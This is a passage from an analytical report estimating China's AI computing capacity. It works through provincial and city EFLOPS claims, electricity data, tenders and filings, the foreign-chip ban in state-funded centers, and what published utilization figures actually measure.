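H100s providing 50 EFLOPS would therefore just fit in Qingyang's racks, if every rack were full and held nothing else. But CCTV News describes the cluster as relying mainly on Chinese chips. With the Huawei system, 50 EFLOPS would need 93 MW, a fifth more than all the racks can supply. The 50 EFLOPS figure can't be in FP32, since that would take about 750,000 H100s and roughly 950 MW.

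Low rack use makes the claim harder to believe. Hanso cites a Beijing industry association that found only 34% to 41% of racks in use in Qingyang, Gui'an and Zhongwei. If 41% of Qingyang's power capacity were in use, each H100-equivalent would have about 0.6 kW, less than even Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 needs. However, these percentages measure racks in use, not power, and a few full AI racks could draw most of the power.

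Most likely, some of the 50 EFLOPS comes from sparse or 8-bit ratings, or the figure includes chips that operators had ordered but not installed. If all the ratings were double the dense FP16 speed, the corrected total would be 25 EFLOPS, which would need about 47 MW of Huawei equipment. That would fit and leave some room for ordinary servers. The rack count may also have been out of date.

Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia and the base of the Horinger cluster, claims a larger total. An admiring newspaper article puts it at more than 125,000 PFLOPS, 96% of it intelligent computing power (廉, 2026). That would be about 7.5% of the national total at the end of 2025, which is believable for one of the country's main clusters. The city's goal of more than 400,000 PFLOPS by the end of 2026 is more demanding. The additional 275 EFLOPS would need about 0.8 GW at full load, more than all of Datong's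 data centers used on average in 2025. If Hohhot announces that it has met the goal, its electricity use should rise by roughly that much, unless many of the chips are idle.

Jiangsu's figure, by contrast, seems suspiciously low. The Jiangsu Provincial Government describes the province's computing power as at the forefront nationally, but its 65.51 EFLOPS of intelligent computing power is only 4% of the national total for the same date and about half of Hohhot's. The figure may be in FP32, which would make it several times larger in FP16. It may also cover only the province's 284 data centers and leave out companies' own servers. Jiangsu's claim to second place is based on a "comprehensive" index, and a province could score well on it without having the second-largest number of chips.

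According to Zhao and colleagues, Ulanqab, also in Inner Mongolia, has "contracted" more than 5 million standard racks. These would have a rated power of 12.5 GW and equal 36% of the racks in use nationwide at the end of 2025. At Datong's average use per rack, they would consume about 73 TWh a year, or 43% of what all of China's computing centers used in 2025. Most of these racks can't exist yet. Companies have signed up to build them, perhaps over many years.

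### How capacity divides between east and west

MIIT gave a regional breakdown with its national total for June 2026, according to ITHome. The EFLOPS and H100-equivalent figures below are calculated from the percentages in that breakdown.

| Region | Share of intelligent computing power | EFLOPS (FP16) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| East | 55.9% | 1,221 | 1.24 million |
| West | 32.6% | 712 | 0.72 million |
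| Center | 10.6% | 232 | 0.23 million |
| Northeast | 0.9% | 20 | 0.02 million |

每日经济新闻's *截至7月底我国智算总规模达到245万PFLOPS* (2026) reports the National Data Administration's figures for a month later, at the end of July. The national total was 2,450 EFLOPS in FP16, with more than 85% in the eight hubs and three zones for coordinating computing with electricity. Not all the hubs are in the west, so this share doesn't show that the west has most of China's AI chips, though it can give that impression.

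The two statements are compatible, but only if the eastern hubs hold a large share of national capacity. The west, center and northeast have 44.1% of capacity. Even if all of that were inside the hubs and zones, at least another 41% of the national total would have to be in eastern hubs or zones to reach 85%. The administration must therefore be counting broad regions such as Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei and the Yangtze River Delta, where many of China's technology companies are, and not just remote clusters like Zhangjiakou and Shaoguan.

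The eight hubs and three zones cover so much of the country's economy that they are almost bound to have most of its computing power, so their 85% share is weak evidence that the program has moved AI computing to new places. It also isn't comparable with the hubs' 174 EFLOPS in early 2025, which was 23% of MIIT's national total, because construction can't have raised the share that much in 16 months. A different number format could explain the gap if FP16 ratings averaged about 3.7 times FP32 ratings, but that ratio is low for a mix of chips that includes many A100s. The older figure may have covered only the clusters.

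Ma's map, compiled from public sources, shows the largest data-center clusters in Inner Mongolia and Ningxia, with smaller ones in the Yangtze River Delta and Guangdong. This doesn't contradict MIIT's split, because large western campuses are easy to map, while the east has more capacity spread over smaller sites and company server rooms. If MIIT's regional shares are right, an estimate that relied on famous western campuses would miss more than half of the country's AI chips.

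Local claims from the west fit within MIIT's total for the region. If the west's share of the national total was the same at the end of 2025 as in June 2026, the region had about 518 EFLOPS. The local figures add up to 419 EFLOPS: 120 for Hohhot, the 2025 targets for Guizhou (150) and Qingyang (100), and Hanso's 2024 figures for Ningxia (31), Sichuan (15) and Chongqing (3). That leaves about 100 EFLOPS for Xinjiang, Qinghai, Shaanxi and the rest of the west. The sum mixes dates and includes targets that Guizhou and Qingyang may have missed, but it suggests that western governments now mostly use the same FP16 basis as MIIT.

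According to the July announcement, the state's monitoring and scheduling platform covers 1,450 EFLOPS, or 59% of the national total. The administration's total must therefore include facilities that the platform doesn't monitor, so it is less likely to rise simply because more facilities connect to the platform. The data for the other 41% must come from surveys, reports by local governments or estimates.

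### Why local figures don't add up to a national total

Adding up local figures can give a misleading total. The figures in Hanso's table of hub progress in 2024 add up to 278 EFLOPS, even though the table has none for the Yangtze River Delta, Beijing or Tianjin. That is well above the official 215.5 EFLOPS for all eight hubs in early 2025. The table mixes number formats, with FP32 for Zhangjiakou, FP16 for Ningxia and unstated formats for the rest. It also lists exactly 50.6 EFLOPS for both Shaoguan and Inner Mongolia, so one of those may be a copying error.

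Targets and contracts are another source of error. In 2022, Datong's *大同市经济发展和人口聚集工作计划*, a development plan with goals for 2023, called for space for 110,000 racks and 1.1 million servers. Datong had 758,000 servers by 2025, about 31% fewer. The city now has 410,000 standard racks of 2.5 kW, but the plan probably meant physical cabinets, so the two rack counts aren't comparable. The plan also expected Datong's economy to reach 200 billion yuan in 2023, but it was only 181.5 billion in 2025.

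Shanxi's provincial plan raises a similar problem. China Daily's *Shanxi accelerates development of national computing power hub* (2025) reports a plan for more than four new intelligent computing centers that year, "with a total computing power exceeding 9,000 PFLOPS". If that figure is the target for the whole province, Datong alone had almost three times as much by September. If it covers only the new centers, it is odd that intelligent computing accounts for just 35% of it.

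Officials also have reasons to report the higher figure when they have a choice. Provincial leaders run the working groups for several hubs, and cities cite their national rankings when they court investors. Datong's five-year plan mentions its third place in a city computing index, and Hohhot is presented as a future "world computing valley". *China's AI compute centers* (Tao 2025) reports that the central government encourages local governments to build somewhat ahead of demand, and that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia offer large facilities with Chinese chips up to 50% off their electricity. An official who uses sparse ratings or counts undelivered chips in an EFLOPS figure may not be breaking any rule, because the rules on what to count are vague or unpublished.

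Hanso reports that Zhongwei now rewards builders only after they find customers and install the equipment. The change should reduce the number of empty buildings in Zhongwei's statistics, although the incentives still reward installing equipment more than using it.

Some chips appear in several totals. A China Mobile server in the Horinger cluster could count toward Hohhot, Inner Mongolia, the hub and the 37.6 EFLOPS that China Mobile manages nationwide. Long-distance computing makes it even less clear which region should count the computing. CCTV News describes data from Chongqing traveling 2,000 kilometers to Xinjiang, where wind and solar energy power the training of large models. Chongqing could include this computing in its supply, while Xinjiang counts the servers. Xinjiang isn't one of the eight hubs, but Hanso found that the Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps, a state organization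 there, had 37 data centers in 2025 and was building ten more.

Much of the western equipment has little to do with AI. Tao writes that many western sites still focus on general-purpose computing and storage. A manager at a local investment company said the same of Zhongwei, where the main business was renting out racks. Chinese analysts have nicknamed the program "Eastern Data Western Storage". A hub's rack count or electricity use can therefore greatly overstate its AI capacity, as Datong's 758,000 mostly ordinary servers suggest.

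Where western sites do have AI chips, the compute per megawatt depends on the type of chip. According to Tao, new guidelines require state-supported data centers to use only Chinese chips. For new state-backed sites in the hubs, an analyst should therefore use Huawei's 2.6 to 4.5 kW per H100-equivalent rather than the H100's 1.75 kW. The 300 MW substation in Datong could power about 170,000 H100s, but only enough Huawei chips to equal 67,000 to 115,000 H100s.

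### Provincial electricity data

Electricity figures avoid most of these problems. They exclude capacity that exists only in contracts, they don't depend on the number format used to measure computing power, and two governments are less likely to count the same meter twice. However, no published study seems to use provincial electricity data systematically to estimate China's AI computing power.

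The closest work is about energy and emissions. Greenpeace's *点亮绿色云端* (2019) has a chapter on data-center energy use in key regions, but it predates both the program and the boom in large AI models. Tsinghua University's *国家“东数西算”枢纽节点绿色算力指数研究报告* (2024) compares the eight hubs by how efficient their equipment and buildings are and how clean their power is. Tsinghua produced it with a research center in Horinger, which has an interest in how Horinger scores.

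The data for such a study would be patchy. Datong and Gui'an together account for about 10 TWh a year, only 6% of the national total for computing centers. Jiangsu probably uses far more than either, but only its growth rate is available. That rate was 23% in October 2026, well below the national rate for internet data services, so demand must have been growing faster in some other provinces. Provincial growth rates could show where new AI sites are starting up, but not how large they are.

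The most promising approach is probably to look for sudden increases in a single city's load and match them to particular campuses. If Hohhot adds 275 EFLOPS in a year, its data centers should draw several hundred megawatts more, and substation permits and satellite images of Horinger could show which sites added the load. As in the national calculation, measuring growth mostly excludes the ordinary servers that obscure AI capacity in totals like Datong's.

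## Project announcements, tenders and state-owned facilities

To match a jump in a city's electricity use to particular data-center campuses, analysts need a list of campuses. They compile one from documents produced before projects open, including investment approvals, energy reviews, tenders, company filings and press releases. These records often include the owner and the type of chip, which electricity statistics don't. But most of them describe plans, and many of the plans from China's AI building boom were never carried out.

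### What each document shows

| Record | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Press release | Someone intends to build | Site, money and chips |
| Investment approval | Developer, location, budget and planned equipment | Whether the developer goes ahead |
| Energy quota or substation approval | Expected power demand | When the site will draw the power, and for what |
| Tender | Equipment wanted, quantity and deadline | Whether any supplier can deliver |
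| Award notice or company filing | Supplier, price and sometimes the customer | Whether the equipment has arrived |
| Acceptance test or electricity bill | Equipment is in place or running | What work it does |

Outsiders rarely see the records in the last row, so most counts stop at the purchase. Some official figures also combine projects at different stages. In a November 2025 report on AI computing infrastructure, MIIT's think tank CAICT gives Shenzhen more than 62 EFLOPS of intelligent computing power, including centers still under construction.

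Officials can block a data center by withholding its energy quota. ChinaTalk's *China's Weird Chip Surplus, Explained*, which summarizes two Chinese articles from November 2024, reports that the state planning agency had stopped approving energy quotas for new data centers, though the agency might make exceptions for sites in the eight national hubs that used Huawei chips. A project outside the hubs that still had no quota was therefore unlikely to go ahead, even if it had been publicly announced.

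A tender is stronger evidence than an approval because the buyer has chosen equipment and set a deadline, but the equipment may be impossible to get. In 2025 Reuters reviewed more than 100 tenders and academic papers for mentions of Nvidia's H200, which has the same peak speed as the H100 but more memory. In one of the tenders, according to NDTV, a company owned by Binhai county in Jiangsu sought 384 H200s in July for delivery by year-end. American rules banned their export to China at the time, and the tender doesn't show whether anyone supplied them.

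Company filings can also show a project's budget and customer. According to LexisNexis' *How Chinese entities are already using Nvidia’s powerful H200 AI chips*, a fuller copy of the Reuters review, Xiaogan Yunqi Data Technology filed plans in October 2025 to install 128 H200 servers for China Unicom by March 2026. The project's cost of 307 million yuan comes to about 2.4 million yuan per server.

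Other purchases suggest this budget is realistic. The *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) from C4ADS, an American nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, covers Chinese procurement contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026. Universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted American-designed chips for 11.9 million yuan, or about 213,000 yuan each. Eight such chips would cost 1.7 million yuan, leaving a reasonable amount for the rest of the server and its installation. These purchases do not prove that Xiaogan Yunqi received its servers.

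Adding up the figures in these documents can mean counting the same chips more than once. Xiaogan Yunqi's servers, for instance, could appear in its own filing, in a supplier's announcement and in China Unicom's records. Some tenders don't involve new chips. A school at Beihang University, for example, sought to rent H200-level computing power.

Analysts can also use prices to find mistakes in reported computing power. TechNode (2026) reports that China Mobile's Guangdong branch won a 155 million yuan contract for a platform with 160 EFLOPS in FP16, using Huawei's Ascend 910C. That would require about 205,000 chips at an impossible price of roughly 760 yuan ($105) each. The intended figure was probably 160 PFLOPS, or about 205 chips. An analyst who used the published number would have added a tenth to China's official total for the end of 2025.

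### Announced and completed centers

The best-known count of China's data-center boom, from a March 2025 investigation by MIT Technology Review, is more than 500 projects announced and at least 150 completed. AIwire's *China’s Race to Build AI Datacenters Has Hit a Wall* (2025) summarizes the investigation. TechRadar credits the numbers to state-affiliated sources, and dates the building boom to 2023 and 2024 and the completions to the end of 2024.

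The ratio of 150 finished centers to 500 announced projects, 30%, isn't a true completion rate, because some of the finished centers may date from before the boom and many of the projects had little time to finish. Sixth Tone places the 500 announcements between late 2023 and early 2024. Since a large computing center takes 8 to 24 months to plan and build, a project announced in early 2024 could have been on schedule and still unfinished at the end of the year.

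Cancellations account for part of the gap. Reuters reviewed government procurement documents and found 11 canceled data-center projects in 2023 and more than 100 in the 18 months before July 2025 (republished in Malay Mail, 2025). If all of those 100 were among the 500 announced projects, about a fifth of the 500 were formally canceled and roughly half were still under construction, delayed or quietly abandoned. However, the overlap is unknown because Reuters counted only projects with procurement records.

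Earlier counts are much smaller. CAICT's 2023 white paper reports 25 AI computing centers in operation and more than 20 under construction. Its preface lists these among the achievements of 2022, but the main text dates the count to June 2023. As of September 2024, China planned to have 50 intelligent computing centers by 2025, and one estimate put the number already under construction at 70, according to Data Center Knowledge's *China's Hectic AI Rollout Has Left Data Centers Idling* (2024). At the other extreme, a CAICT engineer told a conference in June 2025 that MIIT had licensed at least 7,000 computing centers.

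| Date | Count | Category |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 25 operating, over 20 under construction | AI computing centers |
| September 2024 | 70 under construction, by one estimate | Intelligent computing centers |
| 2023 to 2024 | Over 500 announced, at least 150 completed | AI data-center projects |
| June 2025 | At least 7,000 licensed | Computing centers, probably of every kind |

The 25 and the 500 may refer to different kinds of facilities. CAICT's 2025 report defines AI computing infrastructure as public facilities that offer computing, data and algorithm services. A private company's training cluster doesn't clearly fit that definition, although the report also describes the big cloud companies' sites. Press counts of "data center projects" may include private clusters and ordinary data centers with a few AI servers.

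Differences in size matter even more. CAICT gives 400 PFLOPS for Wuhan's AI computing center and 3,555 PFLOPS for 20 centers connected to a platform in Wuxi, an average of about 180 PFLOPS each. China Mobile's center in Harbin has 6,930 PFLOPS, or 6.9 EFLOPS. If the 150 completed centers were all the size of Wuhan's, they would have a combined 60 EFLOPS, only 8% of MIIT's national total for March 2025. To account for that total, they would have to average 5 EFLOPS, about 70% of Harbin's capacity. Most of China's AI computing power must therefore be in a few very large centers or in clusters that these counts leave out.

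The term "10,000-card cluster" can mean different things. An Lin, a research director at Alibaba Cloud, calls a cluster "fake" if its 10,000 chips are scattered across several data centers, and "pseudo" if they are in one building but can't work on a single model together. All of these chips belong in a national total, but only a true cluster can train one model on all 10,000.

Investment totals vary at least as much as project counts. In its July 2025 review, Reuters found state investment of 2.4 billion yuan in 2023, 24.7 billion in 2024 and 12.4 billion so far in 2025, for a total of 39.5 billion. Four months later, according to TechInformed, another Reuters review of tenders found more than $100 billion (about 700 billion yuan) in state funding since 2021, almost 18 times the July total. Two extra years from before the boom can't explain the difference, so the later review must have counted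 something broader, perhaps the full planned cost of each project.

### The planned data centers in Xinjiang and Qinghai

For an investigation published in July 2025, Bloomberg reporters used investment approvals, tenders and company filings to study data centers planned in the deserts of western China. According to RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs*, local governments in Xinjiang and Qinghai approved 39 projects in the last quarter of 2024. The plans called for about 115,000 Nvidia H100s and H200s, which the United States barred Nvidia from selling to China.

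If the chips existed, they would provide 114 EFLOPS, about 14% of China's official total for June 2025. They would need about 0.2 GW at full load, only 1% of the average load of all Chinese computing centers that year.

By June 2025, at least seven of the 39 projects (18%) had moved beyond approval and were either under construction or had won tenders for AI computing services. About 70% of the planned computing power was in a single compound backed by the Xinjiang government, so the seven projects' share of that power was roughly 70% or more if they included the compound, and 30% or less if they didn't.

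The reporters also confirmed construction at a site outside Yiwu, a county in Xinjiang's part of the Gobi Desert, according to Asia Business Daily's *China Secures 115,000 Nvidia AI Chips to Build Data Centers*. Construction shows that the project is real, but not which chips will be installed there. The article's headline goes well beyond this evidence by presenting planned purchases as chips China already has.

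Bloomberg couldn't confirm the 115,000 chips. People familiar with American investigations into chip exports, and others who knew China's black market, had not heard of plans on this scale and doubted that any smuggling network could supply more than 100,000 advanced chips. American officials estimated that about 25,000 restricted Nvidia chips had reached China, less than a quarter of what the plans required. The Xinjiang government and MIIT did not respond to questions. Nvidia said that posting requests for restricted chips online was very different from building a working data center, and that it provided no service or repairs for such chips.

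Reuters later found a tender from the same region, in which a company called Urumqi Jiangsuan set out plans in June 2025 for a 20-EFLOPS hub with more than 8,000 H200s, 12,000 Nvidia gaming cards and 4,500 servers containing Huawei's Ascend 910C. This equipment would provide more than 20 EFLOPS. The H200s would supply about 8 EFLOPS, and the Huawei servers would add 14 if they had four chips each, or 28 if they had eight. The company may have left some of the equipment out of its total, or used a different number format.

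This evidence makes large-scale construction in Xinjiang very likely, and Reuters found that most of the state investment in the first part of 2025 went there. It is much less certain that the Nvidia chips are there. The contracts that C4ADS examined show restricted chips reaching research institutions, but in the dozens rather than the tens of thousands. Local electricity use would test this better than more tenders would. The main compound's share of the chips would draw about 140 MW at full load, which should be noticeable in a desert county's electricity statistics.

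### Who owns the facilities

The Chinese business magazine Caijing, as reported by ChinaTalk, divides the main builders into technology companies, state telecom operators, and local governments with their state-owned companies. It projected that Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu would invest more than 130 billion yuan in 2024, based on their spending in the first half of the year. China Mobile and China Telecom planned to spend 84.5 billion yuan on computing. Local governments and state companies had launched at least 30 tenders worth 27.5 billion yuan by mid-October.

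Private companies are the largest group in these figures, and their lead was probably bigger than shown, because Caijing had no figures for Huawei or ByteDance, which aren't listed on a stock exchange. On the other hand, China Unicom, the third state operator, hadn't disclosed its spending on computing, and the technology companies' capital spending includes land and other things besides chips.

The telecom operators run both large training sites and smaller regional ones. China Telecom's plan includes two public AI computing centers in Inner Mongolia and Guizhou, and larger centers near the main eastern cities. Its Xinjiang subsidiary operates at least four data centers, according to C4ADS (2026), which used contracts to trace the subsidiary's facilities and customers.

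Local-government investment companies tend to own smaller centers meant to attract AI businesses to a city. Many lacked the expertise to run them, and some newer contracts are meant to correct this. The contract for a 200 million yuan project in Dezhou, Shandong, requires the contractor to operate the center for at least five years and earn a minimum income from it each year. The state planner has banned local governments from taking part in small computing projects and tightened its scrutiny of data centers planned after March 20, 2025.

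National supercomputing centers contribute little to the AI total, and they are becoming harder to distinguish from commercial and AI computing facilities. CAICT's 2023 white paper reports that server makers built six of the ten fastest machines on China's 2022 supercomputer list and installed them at internet companies that sell computing commercially. A municipal center in Ningbo combines supercomputing with AI computing. A press release about a "supercomputing center" may therefore describe a machine for weather models, a set of AI servers for rent, or both.

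The owner, the operator and the main user can also be different organizations. Baidu and the carmaker Chang'an built a center of about 1.4 EFLOPS that Chang'an uses for self-driving research. State-owned centers rent chips to private developers, whose names usually don't appear in the centers' procurement records.

### China Mobile's records

Because China Mobile follows state purchasing rules, its purchases are better documented than those of almost any private company. Caijing found two tenders in which China Mobile sought more than 9,200 servers with Huawei's Ascend chips. Such servers usually hold four to eight chips each, so the tenders covered about 37,000 to 74,000 chips. If the chips were 910Bs, they would provide 10 to 29 EFLOPS, or roughly 10,000 to 30,000 H100-equivalents. Most of that range comes from uncertainty about the number of chips per server, which the full tender documents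 might specify.

The names of winning bidders help identify the chips. MLex reports that China Mobile's 2025–26 tender included a package for CANN, Huawei's software for Ascend chips, and that all three winners were Huawei partners selling Ascend servers. Suppliers' announcements can provide missing prices. Digital China Group, a listed company, said that one of its units had won a 2.5 billion yuan order from China Mobile for AI servers and supporting products, according to Reuters' *Brief*.

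Not every big telecom order is for AI. The Next Web's *China Telecom’s $1.7bn server deal hands Huawei a big win* (2026) describes a tender for 40,000 "high-performance" servers, with most of the business going to chips tied to Huawei's ecosystem. The average price is only $42,500, about an eighth of the cost per server in the Xiaogan project, so these are probably ordinary servers with Huawei-designed processors. Counting them as eight-chip AI servers would then overstate the number of AI chips by 320,000.

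China Mobile's largest published figure is the hardest to interpret. In September 2026, China Daily reported that the "contracted scale" of the company's AI data centers exceeded 7 GW. If 7 GW is the sites' total power and they used only Huawei chips, which need 2.6 to 4.5 kW per H100-equivalent, they could run 1.6 to 2.7 million H100-equivalents. The official total for all of China was about 2.2 million at the end of June.

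Most of the 7 GW therefore can't yet be running AI chips. The figure may include buildings that China Mobile has only agreed to construct, or space that customers have reserved for later. The company was also reported to manage 37.6 EFLOPS nationwide in early 2025, which would need only 0.1 to 0.2 GW. The 7 GW belongs in a forecast rather than an estimate of current compute.

Private companies' purchases are known mainly through leaks. TechNode (2025) cites unnamed sources who said ByteDance planned to buy more than 40 billion yuan of Ascend chips in 2026, after buying almost none in 2025. That purchase alone would be worth slightly more than all the state investment Reuters found from 2023 to mid-2025. Capacity's *Huawei AI chip gains orders from ByteDance and Alibaba* (2026) also cites unnamed sources, who said the two companies planned to buy Huawei's latest chip. Alibaba and Tencent publish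 their total capital spending, but the totals don't show how many chips they bought or where they put them.

### The ban on foreign chips in state-funded centers

In November 2025, two people told Reuters that Chinese regulators had issued guidance requiring new data centers with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. Free Malaysia Today's *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres* (2025) reports that projects less than 30% complete had to remove any foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them. China Economic Review's *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres* reports that regulators would decide case by case on projects further along.

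The rule changes how much compute a megawatt supports, by an amount that depends on which chips a site replaces. Huawei chips need 2.6 to 4.5 kW per H100-equivalent, so a site that switched to them from smuggled H200s would lose between a third and three-fifths of its computing power per megawatt, while one that switched from H20s would gain roughly 50% to 160%. If the ban applied to all the Xinjiang and Qinghai projects and they kept the same power supply, their planned 115,000 H100-equivalents would fall to between 45,000 and 77,000. Huawei's power range may not apply to centers that use chips from Cambricon, MetaX or Moore Threads, the other domestic suppliers that TechInformed names.

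Some state-linked sites may still have foreign chips. Kaohoon International's *China Orders State-Funded Data Centers to Drop Foreign AI Chips* says the order's scope is unclear, and older centers may have kept their Nvidia hardware. Xiaogan Yunqi's H200 servers were for a state telecom operator, but whether the ban covers the project depends on its funding and how much of it was already complete. Fortune (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that China plans to spend about 2 trillion yuan on data centers over five years. Under the plan, domestic companies would supply at least 80% of core technologies such as chips, which would leave some room for foreign ones.

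### Whether the best-documented centers train leading models

Most local centers are too small to train a leading model. CAICT's 2025 report estimates that training a model with hundreds of billions of parameters requires a cluster of about 10,000 high-end chips, while centers of around 100 PFLOPS are enough for fine-tuning or running finished models. Its example is Llama 3, which Meta trained on about 16,000 H100s in 54 days. At the same efficiency, a 100-PFLOPS center would need about 23 years to train it, while China Mobile's Harbin center could do it in about four months.

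The state-owned telecom operators also train large models themselves. China Mobile used a cluster of Chinese chips to train a 200-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens (short pieces of text), and China Telecom has trained models with a trillion parameters in Shanghai. An estimate of training compute that excluded all state-owned facilities would miss this work, as well as any training that private developers do on chips rented from the operators.

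But the operators' hardware is not typical of the country. ChinaTalk mentions reports that China Mobile used Chinese chips for 85% of the computing infrastructure it built in 2024. Nationally, Chinese companies supplied only about 30% of the AI chips sold that year, according to IDC data in CAICT's report. An analyst who applied China Mobile's mix to the whole country would get a domestic share almost three times the IDC figure.

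Usage figures also suggest that the most important chip buyers are outside the state sector. CAICT's 2025 report attributes 53% of AI computing use to internet companies, 9% to government and 4% to telecom companies. However, the 53% also appears in CAICT's 2023 white paper, so the breakdown may be several years out of date. The figures cover use rather than ownership, and some of the internet companies' computing could take place in state-owned buildings.

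CAICT gives few useful numbers for the private companies' own clusters. For Alibaba Cloud, it reports a system that can expand to 100,000 chips, which is a design limit and not an installed total. For ByteDance's cloud business, Volcano Engine, it mentions large sites in Inner Mongolia and Anhui without giving their capacity.

Private sites still need land and power, so local permits can reveal details that the owners don't publish. For example, the 300 MW substation in Datong serves the Huoshanyun Taihang computing center. "Huoshanyun" means "Volcano Cloud", which suggests a link to ByteDance, whose cloud business is Volcano Engine. If the link is real, the substation's environmental permit contains more information about the size of that site than CAICT's description of Volcano Engine does.

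## Reports of idle capacity and what utilization rates measure

Approvals and permits can show that a data center exists, but not whether anyone uses it. Analysts turn to published utilization rates for that. The most official-looking rate is a mistranslation. Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (2026) gives an "overall utilization rate" of 71.4% for the country's computing facilities. Zhou and Tang, who covered the same press conference for Xinhua in Chinese, use the term 整体上架率, the overall rack fill rate. So does ITHome, which attributes the figure to Xie Cun, the MIIT official in charge of information and communications.

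The 71.4% figure is a fill rate, meaning that about seven in ten cabinets have equipment in them. Those machines could all be idle, and many of them are ordinary servers. Treating the figure as a utilization rate would imply that China's computing equipment was working for most of the day. Applied to the June 2026 total of 2,185 EFLOPS, that would mean about 1.6 million H100-equivalents working around the clock.

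The EFLOPS total counts chips that operators have installed. Empty cabinets add nothing to it, so multiplying it by the fill rate is a mistake even as a correction for empty space.

A careful reader of the English article might have noticed that the number was too high. ChinaTalk's summary of two Chinese magazine articles from November 2024 gives 40% to 60% as a reasonable utilization rate for public cloud services. China's data centers as a whole, including half-empty ones in small cities, probably don't exceed that range.

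The same confusion affects policy targets. The Strategist contrasts a government goal of more than 60% utilization with rates of 20% to 30% at some western data centers. Sixth Tone's *Can China's Unused Data Centers Get a Second Life?* says the goal was to bring 60% of data centers online by the end of 2025. Both goals probably refer to the rack fill rate, the measure MIIT reports nationally. If so, China had passed the target by June 2026, and it's wrong to compare the target with figures for how much customers use the machines.

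### Four percentages for one facility

According to Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say*, Zheng Zheng, a manager at Shanghai Science and Technology Network Communication, told a conference in November 2026 that the industry should track three rates: the share of equipment in racks, the share allocated to customers, and the share in effective use. Estimating training compute requires separating the last rate into how much of the time chips are busy and how fast they run relative to their rated speed, because a chip can be busy all day and still run well below that speed.

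Suppose a data center has cabinets for 10,000 AI chips. The owner has installed 8,000 chips and rented out 4,800 of them. On average, 2,400 of the rented chips are running a job, and together they do as much arithmetic as 960 chips would at full rated speed.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rack fill | 8,000 of 10,000 places | 80% |
| Chips rented | 4,800 of 8,000 | 60% |
| Time that rented chips are busy | 2,400 of 4,800 | 50% |
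| Share of peak speed while busy | 960 of 2,400 | 40% |

An official could truthfully report that the center is 80% full and a journalist that 70% of its chips are idle, since only 2,400 of the 8,000 installed chips are running. An engineer could add that the center delivers 12% of its rated computing power, equivalent to 960 of the 8,000 chips running at full speed. The official EFLOPS total would include all 8,000 chips. Electricity use would reflect the 2,400 running chips plus the idle draw of the other 5,600.

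Even well-run training clusters fall far short of peak speed, so the last row of the table doesn't measure idleness. CAICT surveyed industry practice for its November 2025 report on AI computing centers and found that 40% to 50% of peak during training is considered very good in China, and that a few operators exceed 50% under specific conditions. A "utilization rate" of 45% could therefore describe a data center that is about half idle or one of the best training clusters in the country.

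Suppliers also advertise a fifth percentage, for how well performance holds up as a cluster grows. According to CAICT's report, Moore Threads gives a figure of 91% for its clusters when they train models with 70 to 130 billion parameters. This figure is relative to the speed of a single machine, so if that machine ran at 30% of peak, the whole cluster would run at about 27%.

### Where the well-known figures come from

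| Figure | Origin | Measure | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5% used | State Information Center, 2024 | Processor (CPU) use | Privately held servers |
| 32% used | TMTPost, for the first half of 2024 | Hours of chip time | AI computing centers |
| Up to 80% unused | Jiazi Guangnian and 36Kr, 2025 | Undefined | Newly built capacity |
| 20% to 30% used | Four unnamed Reuters sources, July 2025 | Undefined | Data centers from the building boom |
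| 80% at some centers, 10% to 20% at others | Caixin, June 2026 | Undefined, perhaps power load | Individual computing centers |
| 71.4% filled | MIIT, June 2026 | Rack fill | All computing facilities |

None of these is the share of time that China's AI chips as a whole are busy.

The lowest figure, below 5%, is the use rate of CPUs, not AI chips, in privately held servers. Pan reported it in *Tech war* in October 2024, citing a study of the public cloud by the State Information Center, a body under the state planning agency. A company's own servers often sit idle because the company buys enough for its busiest hour. CPU use is also a poor guide to how heavily AI servers are used, because the AI chips do most of the arithmetic and the CPU mainly feeds them data.

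As the 5% figure spread, it was no longer identified as a rate for CPUs. The material that ChinaTalk summarizes says only that the rate for "privatized computing resources" is generally no more than 5%, in an argument about how to use AI computing power more efficiently. It recommends providing more of that power through the cloud, as Alibaba Cloud and Huawei Cloud, which both sell cloud services, had proposed to several government departments.

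TMTPost, a Chinese technology publication, has the best-defined figure. It estimated that AI computing centers supplied 1.7 billion card-hours in the first half of 2024 and that customers used 560 million. (A card-hour is one AI chip available for one hour.) The ratio is 33%, though TMTPost gives 32%. Dividing by the 4,368 hours in those six months shows how many chips the estimate covers:

1,700,000,000 ÷ 4,368 ≈ 389,000 chips, of which about 128,000 were in use.

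That is a small part of China's stock. CAICT cites IDC data showing sales of more than 2.7 million AI accelerators in 2024, about seven times as many. TMTPost's estimate probably covers centers that rent chips to the public and leaves out the clusters that large technology companies run for themselves. If the centers in the estimate had a fifth of the country's chips, and the other chips were busy 60% of the time, the national rate would be about 55%. The split and the 60% are invented, but they show that a rate of about a third could be correct for those centers and still be much too low for the country as a whole.

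MIT Technology Review's March 2025 investigation popularized the claim that up to 80% of new computing capacity was unused. In its summary, AIwire credits the claim to the Chinese news outlets Jiazi Guangnian and 36Kr. The figure is an upper limit and applies only to newly built capacity, but headlines tend to omit both qualifications.

New data centers are always partly empty. *GDS Q3 2026* (Sean, 2026), an article about one of China's largest data-center landlords, reports that new halls take 12 months to fill. If a company opened identical halls at a steady pace for a year and each filled evenly over 12 months, the halls would be half empty on average at the end of the year, even with plenty of customers. An idle rate of 80% therefore suggests weak demand, but only perhaps 30 percentage points of it are beyond what normal filling would explain.

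The 20% to 30% range comes from the July 2025 Reuters article in Malay Mail. Four unnamed sources gave the estimate, and the article doesn't define utilization or separate AI chips from other equipment. It mostly covers centers backed by local governments. The 20% lower bound also follows from "up to 80% unused", so the two figures may not be independent. The Strategist's 2026 article gives the same range for some western data centers, but it probably relies on the same reporting and so adds no new evidence.

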